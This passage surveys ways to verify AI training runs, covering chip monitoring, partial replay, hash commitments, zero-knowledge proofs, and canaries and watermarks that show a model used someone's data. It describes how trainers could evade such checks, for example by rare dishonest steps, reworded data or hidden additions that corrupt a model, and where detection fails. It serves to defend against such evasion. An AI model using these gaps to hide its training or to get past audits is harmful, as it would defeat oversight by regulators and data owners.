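Governments may want similar checks on the largest training runs. Shavit (2023) proposed that they monitor the chips used for training, so that countries could verify that others were complying with an agreement. Later proposals added ways to recompute parts of a run.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which the trainer sends the full transcript to a data centre that both sides trust, and the data centre reruns segments of it. Chips could also occasionally save snapshots of the parameters during training. The trainer would then have to show that the transcript is "the only feasible one" that leads to these snapshots. An exact collision breaks that condition, because two transcripts would fit the same snapshots.

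*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes declared from undeclared computing. Rerunning parts of a declared run can show that it happened as described, but not that the trainer did nothing else. The paper therefore proposes estimating a data centre's total computing from measurements such as power use. If the declared runs account for only 80% of the total, the trainer has to explain the other 20%. The paper lists as an open problem how to test for data and code designed to fool partial reruns. Power measurements would be too coarse to reveal extra training on a single book.

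Checking a random sample of steps detects widespread cheating well but rare cheating poorly. The table shows the case where the verifier replays 1% of steps.

| Dishonest steps | Chance of replaying at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that replays 1% of steps during training. At every step, it records hashes of the batch and of a compressed summary of the parameters before and after the update. The trainer has to declare each batch when the step runs, so it cannot search for a substitute after a complaint. A verifier can later check whether a given text was in the recorded data. This check finds exact copies but misses reworded ones, because their hashes differ.

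In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system detected secret additions, which memorisation tests mostly miss. It caught them with near certainty at the levels earlier studies had found sufficient to corrupt a model. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The fast version runs on the trainer's own machines, and it is secure only if the trainer cannot alter or imitate a deliberately obscured program. Liu and Sharma say a cryptographic proof could replace this program but would be slower.

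Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a design that combines replay with zero-knowledge proofs:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting parameters and a description of the training procedure.
2. During training, the trainer publishes hashes of intermediate results at each step. A device controlled by the auditor records the traffic between machines, so the trainer can't invent a computation that never took place.
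3. The auditor picks a step and some of its numbers at random. The trainer reruns the step and proves that those numbers match the hashes and follow from the committed data.

Checking only some of the numbers greatly reduces the computation the proof requires. If 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, 4,605 random checks miss them all with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. If only 0.1% are wrong, that probability rises to about 1%. To catch the errors, the auditor also has to pick a training step where they occur.

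Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, mostly to make the arithmetic repeatable. They have not built it, and they expect a working prototype to take about three years. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest, they think, is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, for a model with at least a million parameters. Earlier systems have proved training steps for larger models, but only after converting the arithmetic to exact numbers. This design has to prove the floating-point calculations that the GPUs performed.

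### Evidence from the finished model

Someone who suspects that a company trained a model on their data usually can't see the training log. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary membership inference can't prove that the data was used, and they describe three methods that can.

The first is to plant a canary, a random string with no other purpose. Suppose a newspaper makes a list of 1,000 possible strings, picks one at random and hides it in the code of a web page. Later, it measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the model had never seen the chosen string, that string would be no more likely than any other to be among the 10 with the lowest loss. In general,

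chance of a false accusation ≤ k ÷ number of possible strings

where the newspaper makes an accusation only if its string ranks among the lowest k. With k = 10, the chance is at most 1%. Nobody has to retrain the model without the page, because the random choice of string provides the comparison.

The string has to be meaningless, so that nobody repeats it elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on Wikipedia but not on the Harry Potter books. It would still assign a higher probability to the hero's real name than to another name the author might have picked, because Wikipedia discusses the books. Comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts has the same problem.

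Watermarking spreads a random signal through the text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into green and red words, and the publisher's text uses slightly more green words than chance would produce. A model trained on enough of this text also tends to use more green words. In one example, a passage expected to contain about 9 green words contains 28. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Researchers have detected training on watermarked text when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked.

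The remaining method is to make the model reproduce the data. Coincidence is very unlikely if the model outputs several hard-to-guess sentences from the data word for word, given a short prompt that doesn't contain them. Even then, the model may have learned them from a copy on another site.

These methods don't depend on gradients, so a collision can't defeat them. If a company presented a log that left out the newspaper's page, it would still have to explain why its model ranked the hidden string so highly. But they can't prove a company didn't use the data. A model may train on a page without memorising the string, and software that cleans web pages may remove hidden text before training. Canaries and watermarks also work only if the data's owner added them before publication.
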